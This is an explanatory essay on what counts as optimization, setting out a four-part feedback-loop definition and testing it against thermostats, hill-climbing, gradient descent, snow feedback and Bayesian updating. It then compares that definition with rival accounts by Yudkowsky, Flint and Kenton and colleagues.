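# Optimization as selection under a feedback signal, and the role of reward functions

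## What the definition says

In everyday use, and in most of mathematics, to optimize is to make something as good as possible by a stated standard. People who study evolution, control engineering or artificial intelligence often need a looser sense of the word, in which optimization is a process that pushes events towards some states rather than others, whether or not anybody wrote the standard down. Under one broad definition, called the feedback definition, optimization happens wherever a feedback loop carries a signal that favours one state over another. This includes a thermostat, natural selection, a rat that learns to press a lever for food, and the training of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

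According to *Defining optimization*, a web page on the problem for researchers who study AI agents, no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted, and people tend to think they know one when they see it. The problem is relevant to AI safety, according to the same page, because powerful AI systems are dangerous through their ability to strongly optimize their surroundings. The feedback definition is one of the simplest and most permissive candidates.

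### The four parts

Written out in full, the definition has four parts:

- Alternatives: a set of things from which the process selects. They may be states of the world, actions, outputs or settings of the parameters.
- A signal: a quantity that depends on which alternative occurs.
- A feedback loop: an arrangement through which the signal changes what the process does next.
- A resulting preference: because of the signal, the process keeps some alternatives, or makes them more likely, at the expense of others.

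The definition applies only when all of these are present. A loaded die has six alternatives and lands on one of them more often than the others, but the result of one throw doesn't affect the next. A thermometer has alternatives and a signal, but the signal doesn't lead to any action. Ramaprasad, writing on management in 1983, included action in his own definition of feedback. According to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, he held that information about the gap between an actual level and a reference level becomes feedback only when it leads to action.

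Selection doesn't require a mind, although the word "selects" suggests someone weighing options. In the simplest thermostats, a strip made of two metals bends as it cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other, and the bend closes a contact that starts the heater. The strip selects heating only in the sense that heating happens because the room is cold. *The Purpose of Purpose* (2021), by Gordon Seidoh Worley, who writes on the philosophy of AI alignment, uses such strips as an example of a single part that is both sensor and controller.

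The word "because" is the most important part of the definition. One way to check whether it applies is to imagine changing the signal and nothing else. If the same states are still favoured, the original signal was not the reason.

### A thermostat and a hill-climbing program

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and reads 18. The signal is the error, 20 − 18 = 2 degrees. The thermostat selects between two actions, heater on and heater off, and through them between room temperatures. Its rule is to run the heater whenever the error is above zero. The loop runs through the room. The heater warms the air, which changes the next reading, and that reading determines whether the heater stays on.

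Suppose the device takes a reading every ten minutes, and the room gains half a degree in that time with the heater on and loses a quarter of a degree with it off. A room that starts at 18 degrees reaches 20 after forty minutes, when the error is zero and the heater stops. Ten minutes later the room is at 19.75 and the heater starts again. The temperature then moves between 19.75 and 20.25. Rooms that start at 15 or 23 degrees end up in the same band. If the owner turns the dial to 17, the band moves to 17. But if the switch jams in the "on" position, the room that started at 18 passes 20 and reaches 24 after two hours. The sensor still works, but its reading has no effect on the heater.

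Now take a program that searches for a good value of a number *x*. It can score any value by the formula 25 − (*x* − 7)², and it starts at *x* = 2, where the score is 0. At each step it changes *x* by one, up or down at random, and it keeps the change only if the score rises. (Programmers call this hill-climbing, because the program only ever goes up.) A typical run looks like this:

| Try | Value tried | Score | Result |
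| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | keep |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | discard, stay at 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | keep |
| 4 | 5 | 21 | keep |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | discard, stay at 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 24 | keep |
| 7 | 7 | 25 | keep |
| 8 | 8 | 24 | discard, stay at 7 |

Once *x* reaches 7, it stops changing, because both neighbours of 7 score only 24. Here the alternatives are the values of *x*, and the signal is whether the new score beats the old one. The process is a loop because each kept value becomes the starting point for the next try. The random changes don't favour any candidate, so the drift towards 7 comes entirely from the rule for keeping changes. If the program instead kept a change only when the score fell, the same random changes would carry *x* away from 7 for ever.

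The program uses only the order of the scores. It would keep and discard the same changes if the top score were 25,000 instead of 25, as long as the order stayed the same. The fourth part of the definition requires only an ordering. In the discussion of *Draft introduction to optimization*, one participant makes the same point about a formalism built on orderings, in which a state can be better or worse than another but how bad it is has no meaning.

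The program can try 8, check the score and go back to 7 without consequence, but the thermostat acts on one room over one evening and can't rerun that evening with the heater off. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* calls the first kind of process selection and the second control. A selection process can generate and evaluate many options before anyone uses one of them, while a control process steers a single course of events. To measure a selection process, an observer can compare the chosen option with others drawn at random from the same set. Measuring a control process means comparing what happened with events that never took place, and somebody has to decide how to imagine those. The feedback definition covers both kinds of process without distinguishing between them.

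### Where the idea comes from

The thermostat belongs to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, which took shape in the 1940s. Andrew Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow spent part of the Second World War on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device failed, but one of the founding texts of cybernetics grew out of the work, which led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the current state and a goal.

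Wiener and Bigelow turned this into a general claim with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Their paper *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) held that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, in which "signals from the goal" reach the object and hold back movements that would otherwise overshoot. A torpedo that seeks its target qualifies, but a clock does not, because its motion, though orderly, is not directed towards a final condition. They also ruled out the gun, since a person can fire it at random, and the roulette wheel, which was designed to have no purpose. They set aside positive feedback, found in some electrical amplifiers, where part of the output returns and strengthens the input instead of correcting it.

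They added that a feedback loop does not guarantee that a machine reaches its goal. If a light-seeking machine overshoots a moving light badly enough, its correction overshoots in the other direction, the swings grow, and the machine misses the light. They compared this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water and swings it more and more widely until the water spills. So a signal can act on behaviour at every moment and still fail to bring about the state it is supposed to favour, which is a reason to keep the fourth part of the definition separate from the third.

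In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch said that what all these systems had in common was "signals in closed paths". On his account, the circuit carried information and the energy involved didn't matter, which is why a strip of metal, a nerve and a line of code can all play the same part.

The hill-climbing program has a different origin. The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in *Selection by Consequences* (1981) that one pattern of causation explains the evolution of species, the learned behaviour of individuals and the evolution of cultures. Variations arise, and their consequences determine which ones persist. In learning, an event that follows an action strengthens the action. Skinner thought that this removed any need to explain things by their purpose. He wrote that a species has eyes because members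 whose variations let them see better were more likely to pass those variations on, and not in order that its members may see better. Skinner (1989) wrote that behaviour is shaped "only by consequences that lie in the past".

Skinner's account, which kept a mechanism but rejected goals, is nearly the reverse of the cybernetic one, in which Rosenblueth and his colleagues explained goals through a mechanism. Skinner also held that selection by consequences occurs only in living things or in machines that living things have made, a limit that the feedback definition lacks.

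Both traditions have their critics. José Burgos complains that no defender of selection by consequences has ever made clear what its special kind of causation is, or why the causation of classical mechanics is not enough. That complaint seems fair against Skinner, but it is much weaker against the feedback definition, which needs only ordinary physical causes arranged in a loop. Auguste Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that behaviourists, cyberneticists and evolutionary biologists alike modelled purpose on artifacts, which get their purpose from outside. This argument also has some merit, since in the examples above the owner chose 20 degrees and a programmer wrote the scoring formula, and the loop explains the origin of neither. The feedback definition leaves the origin of the signal open, so it can cover both the thermostat and natural selection, where nobody chose the signal.

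The short modern version comes from an August 2020 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum. The exchange was in the comments under Kaj_Sotala's *nostalgebraist* (2020), a post about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to go wrong once people aim at it. Worley had described optimization as making the world more likely to be one way than another. Demski replied that just about any element of the world does that. Worley then tightened the definition to "anytime there is a feedback loop there is optimization". Demski found this better but raised several objections, and Worley replied that the feedback loop was the closest and most general model he knew, and that a better one might exist.

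His sentence also mentions only the loop. *The Purpose of Purpose* adds the alternatives, the signal and the resulting preference. In it, Worley divides a feedback system into a system with inputs and outputs, a sensor that reads the outputs, a controller that adjusts the inputs, and a signal from sensor to controller. He writes that these together create a target. He mostly has negative feedback in mind but does not exclude positive feedback, so his version is broader than the 1943 one.

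### The textbook sense

Mathematicians and computer scientists usually use "optimization" in a narrower, textbook sense, which Alex Flint describes in *The ground of optimization* before offering his own definition. An optimization problem consists of an objective function, which gives the quantity to maximize or minimize, and a feasible region, the set of permitted answers. An optimization algorithm is a program that outputs the solution or something close to it.

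The textbook sense of optimization and the feedback definition overlap, but each covers cases the other doesn't. Minimizing (*x* − 7)² over the real numbers is optimization in the textbook sense. A square is never negative, and this one is zero only when *x* is 7, so the answer is 7. Finding it this way doesn't require trying a value and responding to the result, so there is no feedback. The thermostat has a loop and a signal, but it doesn't produce the solution to a problem. Hill-climbing usually counts in both senses, but not always. If the score has a second, higher peak of 100 at *x* = 20, with lower scores in between, a program that starts at 2 and moves one step at a time will still stop at 7. It has selected under a signal throughout without finding the best element of the set.

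Even specialists, though, apply the word "optimization" to systems that no one has given a problem to solve. *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization*, by Michael Ferris and Stephen Wright, describes physical and biological systems that behave "in accordance with optimization principles".

### Policies, rewards and training

In AI, a policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A chess program's policy, for example, maps the position on the board to a move. In modern systems the policy is often a neural network, so changing its parameters changes the policy. Training is the process of changing those parameters in response to results.

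A reward function is a rule that assigns a number, called the reward, to a state, an action or an output. For chess, it might give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning. It roughly works by making actions more likely when higher reward has followed them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines the idea, held by some researchers, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a "received scalar signal", where scalar means a single number. The paper sets out to specify the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

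Writing a reward function is easy for chess but hard for something like a helpful answer. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual workaround, which is to collect human preferences, model them, and train on the result. The feedback signal is then an estimate of what people like.

The most common method for adjusting the parameters is gradient descent. The program calculates which direction reduces the quantity and takes a small step that way, rather than trying a random change and checking whether it helped. Suppose the quantity to reduce is (*x* − 7)² again, and *x* is 2. The slope there is 2 × (2 − 7) = −10, so the quantity falls as *x* rises. With a step size of 0.1, the program raises *x* by 0.1 × 10, to 3. The slope at 3 is −8, so the next value is 3.8, and the one after that is 4.44. Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 7. For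 a neural network, the program calculates a slope for every parameter and adjusts all the parameters at once.

Gradient descent still fits the four parts of the definition, though slightly less well than hill-climbing does. The alternatives are parameter settings, the slope is the signal, and each new setting determines the next slope. But the program selects a direction using information about settings it has not visited, rather than trying neighbouring settings and rejecting some of them.

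When training ends, engineers commonly fix the parameters and deploy the policy. The reward function may never run again, but the policy keeps acting in ways that the reward favoured. A finished model can seem to have a purpose even though it has no feedback of its own. Worley's answer in *The Purpose of Purpose* is that the feedback "happened during the training process". He treats a spoon the same way, because it contains no feedback loop but a person shaped it through one.

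A definition this broad raises the question of what it excludes. Loops are everywhere in nature, and if nearly everything optimizes, calling something an optimizer tells us very little. Even a bottle cap keeps water in a small set of places it would otherwise leave, but hardly anyone would call the cap an optimizer. A second question is which part of a trained system's history the definition picks out. Worley's reply points to the training. But *Mesa-Optimization*, an introduction for beginners, explains that an optimizer such as gradient descent or evolution can produce a second optimizer, and gives complex AI systems and human beings as examples. If a trained policy carries out its own search as it runs, there are two loops, and their signals need not favour the same states.

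## Cases that test the feedback definition

Worley came to the feedback definition during an argument about how much optimization explains. In the comments under Kaj_Sotala's post, Demski had said that many broadly intelligent processes are not best understood as optimization. Another commenter, Dagon, who considered feedback mechanisms, evolution and the usual theories of rational decision to be optimizers, asked for examples. Demski gave a list that began with logic and belief updating, and suggested that "hardly anything is just optimization".

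Worley agreed not to call logic and belief optimization, because those processes work on a map of the world, not the world itself. In other cases, he wanted to use "optimization" for whatever makes the world more likely to be one way than another. Demski replied that nearly everything does this, so Worley narrowed the term to feedback loops.

### Demski's objections

Demski first asked which feedback loops Worley meant. Negative feedback works against departures from some level, so if only negative feedback counts, all optimization seems to become homeostasis, the holding of a quantity near a steady value. But some optimization has no such level, because more is better. For example, a firm that maximizes profit doesn't cut back when profit passes a certain figure.

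If positive feedback counts too, the definition covers things that hardly look like optimization. Demski's example was a planet with plenty of water, where snow makes the surface more reflective, so the planet absorbs less heat, gets colder and gains more snow. He was unsure about this case and allowed that it might be fine to call it optimization.

Demski's next case was guess-and-check search, in which a program draws candidates at random, scores each one and keeps the best. He considered this definitely optimization in the broad sense, but he doubted that it even counts as a positive feedback loop. The program samples each point independently, so finding one improvement doesn't help it find another.

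He also objected that a loop seems to need a target that something can measure, but an agent can aim at a flourishing galactic civilization in the far future. Demski considered whether the loop could instead run inside the agent's head as it searches for better plans. He thought this would not always work, because the agent might only be following a hardwired policy, a fixed rule that steers towards the distant goal. Such an agent has feedback with its environment only in the loose sense that a rock does. It would still be optimizing by the standard of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which requires only that the agent make the world end up surprisingly high on some measure.

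Worley said he was happy to count all of these as optimization. He granted that the loop definition makes it hard to say how much optimization a system contains, and that a better general model might exist. He thought his earlier, looser wording came closer to what he wanted.

This reply is a more serious concession than accepting the snow case, which only makes the definition less useful. If the hardwired policy optimizes for a goal that isn't part of any feedback loop, then optimization doesn't require a loop, and the definition is false as a general account. Returning to the looser wording doesn't help, because Demski had already pointed out that it covers nearly everything.

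### The same cases with a signal and alternatives

The four-part definition is more detailed than Worley's sentence, so it may handle these cases better. Neither Worley nor Demski applied it to them in the exchange, and the verdicts below are inferred from the definition rather than taken from published work.

**Homeostasis.** The four parts require only that the signal favour some alternatives over others, and "higher is better" is enough. If the hill-climbing program scores *x* by *x* itself, it keeps every upward step and never settles. This can be described as homeostasis if we add a target of a billion and call the remaining distance the error. While *x* is far below a billion, though, the program would take the same steps with a target of two billion, so adding the target doesn't help explain them.

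A thermostat has a set point, the temperature on the dial, and a comparator, the part that measures the gap between the reading and the set point. Many negative feedback systems have neither. Suppose a tank gains 10 litres a minute from a tap and loses a twentieth of its contents each minute through a hole. At 300 litres it loses 15 a minute, so the level falls, and at 100 litres it loses 5, so the level rises. The tank settles at 200 litres, although no part of it stores that number. If the flow from the tap doubles, it settles at 400.

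Hunger seems a messier example. Certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, become more active in response to a hormone from an empty stomach and less active in response to hormones from a full gut and from fat cells. These neurons affect appetite, body heat and pain tolerance. This is clearly feedback, but it would be hard to identify a single set point or error signal.

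**Snow.** The alternatives are levels of snow cover, and the signal is the heat the planet absorbs. This heat feeds back on snow cover through the temperature, making some levels more likely and others less likely. Changing the signal alone also changes the result. If soot made the snow darker than bare ground, more snow would mean more absorbed heat, and the feedback would limit snow cover. The fuller definition therefore doesn't exclude this case.

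The snow loop differs from the thermostat in that its result depends on where it starts, but a rule that excluded it for that reason would also exclude hill-climbing. Suppose the planet is in balance at 40 per cent snow cover, and any distance from that point grows by half each decade. A planet that starts at 42 per cent goes to 43, then 44.5, then 46.75. One that starts at 38 goes to 37, then 35.5, then 33.25. The loop adds snow only when cover is already above 40 per cent, while the thermostat brings a cold room and a warm room to the same band. Hill-climbing can depend on its starting point too. With one peak at 7 and another at 20, where the program starts can decide which peak it reaches.

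A more promising rule would require that the standard can change while the machinery stays the same, as when someone turns a dial or edits a scoring formula. Snow has no comparable setting, but the rule would still need careful wording. Soot reverses the direction of the loop and leaves the rest of the planet unchanged, so it could count as a change of standard.

**Guess-and-check.** Suppose a program draws whole numbers from 0 to 20 at random, scores them by the earlier formula, 25 − (*x* − 7)², and holds on to the best so far. Its first five guesses might go like this:

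| Guess | Score | Best so far | Numbers that would beat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 9 of 21 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 7 of 21 |
| 15 | −39 | 3 | 7 of 21 |
| 6 | 24 | 6 | 1 of 21 |
| 9 | 21 | 6 | 1 of 21 |

The signal doesn't affect the next guess, only which number the program keeps. That still makes a loop, because the kept number determines whether the program accepts later guesses. For example, the program rejects 9 at the end, but would have kept it as the second guess. So guess-and-check meets the four-part definition. Demski was right that this isn't positive feedback, since each success makes the next one less likely. Here the chance of an improvement falls from 9 in 21 to 1 in 21.

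However, this verdict depends on how the program is written. If it recorded all five guesses with their scores and chose the best at the end, it would still return 6, but no score would affect anything before the final choice, so on a strict reading there would be no loop. A defender of the definition can answer that choosing the best item from a list means going through it and remembering the best so far, which is itself a loop. That may be true of most programs, but it's odd for the answer to depend on how the program keeps track of scores when the guesses and the result are the same. For processes that Demski would class as selection and not control, the signal seems to matter more than the loop.

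**The hardwired policy.** A fixed rule can be part of a feedback loop. The thermostat's rule never changes, yet the thermostat fits the definition. Demski's agent lacks a signal that depends on the distant goal. For example, a spacecraft might carry a fixed list of engine burns for a ten-thousand-year journey and have no instrument that could register its arrival. If the destination moved, the burns would stay the same. The fuller definition therefore still misses this case, at least for the spacecraft alone.

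The feedback definition can apply to an earlier stage. If engineers compared thousands of lists in a simulator before launch, the lists were the alternatives and the simulated arrival was the signal, although it was only an estimate of the real goal, which nobody could observe. The engineers' work was then the optimization, and the spacecraft is its product, much like Worley's spoon. If the list came about by accident, there was no loop at any stage, and a successful journey counts as luck under the definition. That verdict is defensible, but it means that an observer who watches only the flight cannot tell whether it resulted from optimization.

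### Beliefs, learning and evolution

The list that opened the exchange raises a different problem. Demski claimed that seeing certain processes as optimization explains little about them, which can be true even when those processes fit the definition.

Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, is Demski's clearest example. Suppose a jar is equally likely to be jar A, in which three quarters of the balls are red, or jar B, in which one quarter are. If someone draws a red ball, the probability of A rises to 3/4 and that of B falls to 1/4. If they put the ball back, mix the balls and draw red again, the probabilities become 9/10 and 1/10. Updating gives each hypothesis a share in proportion to its previous probability and to how well it predicted the draw, which Demski called "proportional response". A process that simply picked the best hypothesis would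 have chosen A and dropped B after the first draw.

The four parts still seem to fit Bayesian updating. The hypotheses are the alternatives, and the signal is how probable each of them made the evidence. Some hypotheses gain probability at the expense of others, and the new probabilities become the starting point for the next update. A supporter of the feedback definition could therefore call updating a kind of selection. But that label would leave out the exact proportion in which the probabilities change, which is what makes the rule correct. A rule that always gave the better hypothesis a probability of 99 per cent would also fit the four parts, but it would be a bad way to form beliefs.

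Demski gave no detailed argument about logic, but the difficulty is that the validity of a proof step doesn't depend on how it scores against other steps. A mathematician's search among possible proofs can be optimization, but the rules that make the finished proof valid are separate from that search. Demski also mentioned radical probabilism, a view of rational belief that permits changes of probability other than Bayesian updates, and thought it even further from optimization. These cases led him to suggest that forming accurate beliefs isn't about optimization at all.

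Demski then extended the suggestion to machine learning, where it is more surprising, since programmers train networks by minimizing a function that measures error. He argued that this function is only a stand-in for the real aim, which is for the network to generalize, or perform well on cases it hasn't met. Nobody can write that aim down as a formula. Some methods for improving generalization add a penalty to the error function, so training still minimizes a function. Dropout instead switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training, without adding a penalty. Researchers also choose between training techniques by how well the resulting networks generalize.

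This shows that the optimization frame is incomplete for machine learning, but training still fits the four parts of the definition, with or without dropout. Demski found both the optimization frame and a learning frame somewhat good for evolution, because evolution's ability to generalize impressed him more than its success on any measurable objective.

### Whether the label predicts anything

If snow, leaking tanks and belief updates all count, calling something optimization may convey very little. The extreme form of this objection is that any course of events maximizes some function, because we can always define one that assigns 1 to a system's exact history and 0 to every other history. A falling stone and a machine that moves at random both perfectly maximize functions defined this way.

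*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* discusses an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. The argument starts from the fact that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes. Since not all behaviour is directed at a goal, showing that a system maximizes a utility function doesn't show that it has a goal. The comment accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that it misses a connection between goals and consistent choice.

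The same issue came up in the 2020 thread, where Dagon suggested that any decision can be an optimization of something. Another commenter, Davidmanheim, replied that such a model isn't useful because it predicts nothing. Demski agreed that if behaviour is the only evidence, any set of actions can be justified by some set of values. He added that people use more than behaviour to judge what someone values.

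*Defining optimization* treats the problem as something a good definition must clarify, not as a serious threat. The feedback definition clarifies it by excluding functions invented afterwards. Such a function isn't a feedback signal, because changing it wouldn't change how the stone fell.

A weaker objection remains, because the definition also covers a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature. The coffee loses heat at a rate that depends on how warm it still is, so it has a feedback loop too. The room's temperature is an attractor, a state that a system approaches from many starting points. *Defining optimization* accepts that attractors represent optimizers, though it calls them boring and finds agents more interesting. This is consistent, but the word "optimizer" then no longer singles out what most people wanted to study.

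The label does predict that changing the signal should change the favoured state and that cutting the loop should remove the preference, as happened when the thermostat's switch jammed. For the coffee, though, ordinary physics already predicts as much. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) sets a higher standard for claims that a living system maximizes some quantity. The quantity needs a precise mathematical definition, and the claim should yield definite predictions that independent experiments can test. The paper's example is vision, which counts single photons, the smallest units of light, almost as well as possible. Experiments could have shown that claim to be false, whereas calling the eye a product of feedback doesn't predict how close it comes to the limit.

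Another reply to triviality is to ask whether describing a system by its goals is shorter or better than describing its mechanism. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make this comparison by calculating the probability that a system is an agent. A device description lists what the system does in response to each input, while an agent description gives a function that the system optimizes. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, which is then updated on the observed behaviour. The probability that the system is an agent becomes *A* / (*A* + *D*), where *A* is the probability that the agent descriptions together assign to the behaviour and *D* is the same for the device descriptions. If *A* = 0.08 and *D* = 0.02, the result is 0.8. In one version of the method, a description's initial weight halves with each extra bit of length, so a description ten bits longer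 than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

Describing a stone as an agent explains little about its motion. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat when the temperature is too low" and the goal description "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much easier to describe as an agent. "It wants to win at Go" is very short, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers. The network plays at a high level even without searching through future moves, and it is close to a real example of Demski's hardwired policy. A test based on description can count it, but the feedback definition can't.

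Orseau and colleagues also tried the method on a small simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move based on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different fixed rules. An agent had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The method classed some paths as better described by a device and others as better described by an agent. The reward function invented in the extreme objection rewards exactly one history, so it has to spell that history out and gains nothing under a penalty for length.

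In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe this approach as measuring how far an objective can compress a description of behaviour, and they find two faults in it. First, if a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short to compress. Second, a test that looks only at what a system actually does can mistake an accident for a purpose. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

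They instead ask whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In one of their examples, a mouse is in the middle of three squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If an experimenter swaps the probabilities of the cheese's two locations, the mouse's chances swap too, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left, whereas the rock does not adapt in any comparable way.

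The test and the feedback definition classify the thermostat differently. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room by half a degree every ten minutes. At 18 degrees the thermostat switches the unit on, and it keeps it on as the room gets colder, reaching 12 degrees after two hours. All four parts of the feedback definition are still present, but the loop now favours cold, as the planet's loop favours snow. For Kenton and colleagues, the thermostat is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt to the change. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the new unit.

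Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. A finished policy won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but training under those effects would have produced a different policy. The spacecraft with its fixed list of burns also fails the test because it won't adapt, while the engineers with their simulator pass. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

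## Rival definitions of optimization

Under the feedback definition, a process is optimization if a feedback signal selected its result. Yudkowsky judges the result by how hard it would have been to reach by chance. Flint looks at how a system changes over time, and Demski looks at what a process can do with its options before it commits to one. The four definitions often classify cases the same way, but for different reasons.

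### Yudkowsky: hitting a small target

Yudkowsky sees the power of a mind as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. His example in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* is a car whose owner wants to travel. Rearranging its parts at random would almost certainly not produce a vehicle, let alone one the owner liked as much as the original, because working cars are a tiny target among all the possible arrangements.

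*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) turns this into a procedure with two inputs, a preference ordering that ranks the possible outcomes and a measure that gives the size of any group of them. If the set of outcomes is finite, the measure can be a count. An observer then counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred and divides by the total.

In the guess-and-check example, 7 is the best of the whole numbers from 0 to 20, and 6 and 8 tie for second. If the program returns 6, three of the 21 numbers are at least as good (6, 7 and 8), so the fraction is 3/21. If it returns 7, the fraction is 1/21. A smaller fraction means more optimization, and Yudkowsky expresses the amount of optimization in bits by taking a logarithm of the fraction.

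This calculation gives the same result whether the program found its number by hill climbing, guessing or solving an equation. Yudkowsky's definition can therefore include the spacecraft that follows a fixed list of engine burns, but the feedback definition leaves it out.

However, the result depends heavily on the two inputs. Yudkowsky describes the measure as giving the probabilities that outcomes would have without optimization. Suppose a ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley. Its position is surprising if every position in the valley counts as equally likely, but not if the observer includes gravity in the background, because the ball was then certain to end up there.

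A commenter in the LessWrong thread *seq rerun aiming at the target* pointed out that if only outcomes matter, gravity is an optimization process for collecting water in the commenter's basement. The commenter suggested fixing this by watching the process act on many different systems and keeping only the goal that all the results share. This seems to help. Gravity also moves water off roofs and down hillsides, so the shared result is that water ends up lower, not that it ends up in the basement. A strong chess program wins from many positions against many opponents, so winning still counts as its goal.

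Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised other problems. One objected to treating a small fraction as evidence of an optimizer. If we knew that any optimizer in the area would hit at least a one-in-a-billion target, an outcome in the best thousandth would be evidence against an optimizer. Whether an outcome is evidence of an optimizer depends on how probable that outcome is with an optimizer and without one, and the fraction supplies only part of that comparison.

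Another reader compared a program that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest of many peaks. If the two landscapes are the same size and the two summits equally rare, both programs get the same score, though the second seems to have done something harder. Yudkowsky replied that this is a difference in effort, which he wasn't trying to measure. A problem that stumps one kind of search can be trivial for another, so effort depends on the searcher. I think it's reasonable to treat effort separately, but it means that a program that needs a million guesses can score the same as one that needs a single calculation.

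### From a quantity to a viewpoint

The 2008 procedure also needs someone to know what the process prefers. If 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking string, an observer could always claim that some mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky's answer was that supposing a preference must shorten the whole description of events, even after adding the length of the statement about what the mind wants and how powerful it is. There must also be no better description that does without the preference. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always does.

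He then argued that describing a system as an optimizer works better than explaining it mechanically when people can disturb the system in ways that make its intermediate steps unpredictable while a narrow final outcome remains predictable. He called this an epistemic criterion because it depends on what an observer can work out. A powerful enough mind might model a human brain as moving parts without needing to mention what the human wanted.

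These remarks were qualifications in 2008 but became the definition in 2026. LessWrong's definition page *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited on 28 May 2026, now opens by calling optimization "a viewpoint we take on a process". We take this viewpoint when supposing that something steered the outcome towards a target makes the outcome easy to predict. The December 2024 version opened by defining optimization as any process that systematically finds solutions better than the previous one. That wording describes hill-climbing fairly well and doesn't refer to an observer.

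The current page illustrates the viewpoint with chess. Someone who plays Magnus Carlsen, or the chess program Stockfish, can't predict the next move but can predict who will win. A ball on a complicated mountain is the opposite case, because you predict its path by following the slope from point to point until the ball falls into a pit. You would predict badly if you assumed that the ball was choosing the quickest way to the bottom and steering around pits to get there. The page therefore treats Stockfish as more of an optimizer than the ball, even if Stockfish could in principle be known in greater detail.

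This is mostly a change of emphasis, since the 2026 wording still includes the measure of target size. But in 2008 an observer could fix an ordering and a measure and then ask how much optimization an outcome showed, whereas under the 2026 wording, whether the ball optimizes depends partly on who is predicting it and what they find easy.

The new page isn't quite consistent, though. Its second sentence describes a mechanism, in which an optimization process searches for actions and plans that it predicts will hit the target. Natural selection makes no predictions, yet the page includes it as an example of a naturally occurring optimizer. The opening sentence does cover natural selection, so it is the better guide to what Yudkowsky means.

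### Flint: returning to a target after a disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization without a preference ordering. In Flint's definition, an optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, to one of a much smaller set, the target configuration set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system is closed, so it includes both the thing that does the optimizing and the thing that changes. For a house under construction, the system includes the builders, their food, the bricks and the plans. If someone knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it, so the system still moves toward a finished house.

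Flint's first worked example is a program that computes the square root of two. The program uses gradient descent to minimize (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x* squared is 2. The slope of this function is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and Flint's code uses a step size of 0.001. With 0.05 the same method is quick enough to follow by hand:

| Step | Estimate | Slope | Next estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | −4.000 | 1.200 |
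| 2 | 1.200 | −2.688 | 1.334 |
| 3 | 1.334 | −1.171 | 1.393 |
| 4 | 1.393 | −0.333 | 1.410 |

The true value is about 1.414. Suppose that after the fourth step, someone overwrites the estimate with 2 while the program is running. The slope there is 16, so the next estimate is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the program goes through the same values again on its way to the answer. Flint points out that this is unusual. Most programs crash or give a wrong result if someone changes an important variable while they run.

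The basin is smaller than *The ground of optimization* suggests, however. Flint writes that the first guess can be any number, but a guess of −1 leads to −1.414, which is also a minimum of the function. A guess of exactly 0 stops the program at once because the slope there is zero. With Flint's step size, a guess of 100 gives a next estimate of about −3,899, and the estimates then grow without limit. The definition allows every basin to have an edge, so these cases don't refute it, but they show that finding the edge takes some work even for a program of a few lines.

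A simpler physical example in the essay is a ball in a valley. The basin is every place in the valley where the ball could start, and the target is the bottom, or each low point if there are several. The ball still rolls down if someone pushes or moves it, but other changes, such as turning it into a cube, stop it from rolling. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the slope, the robot lifts the ball over it. Flint considers this system a stronger case of optimization because it withstands more kinds of disturbance, and he sees a continuous range from the ball to the robot.

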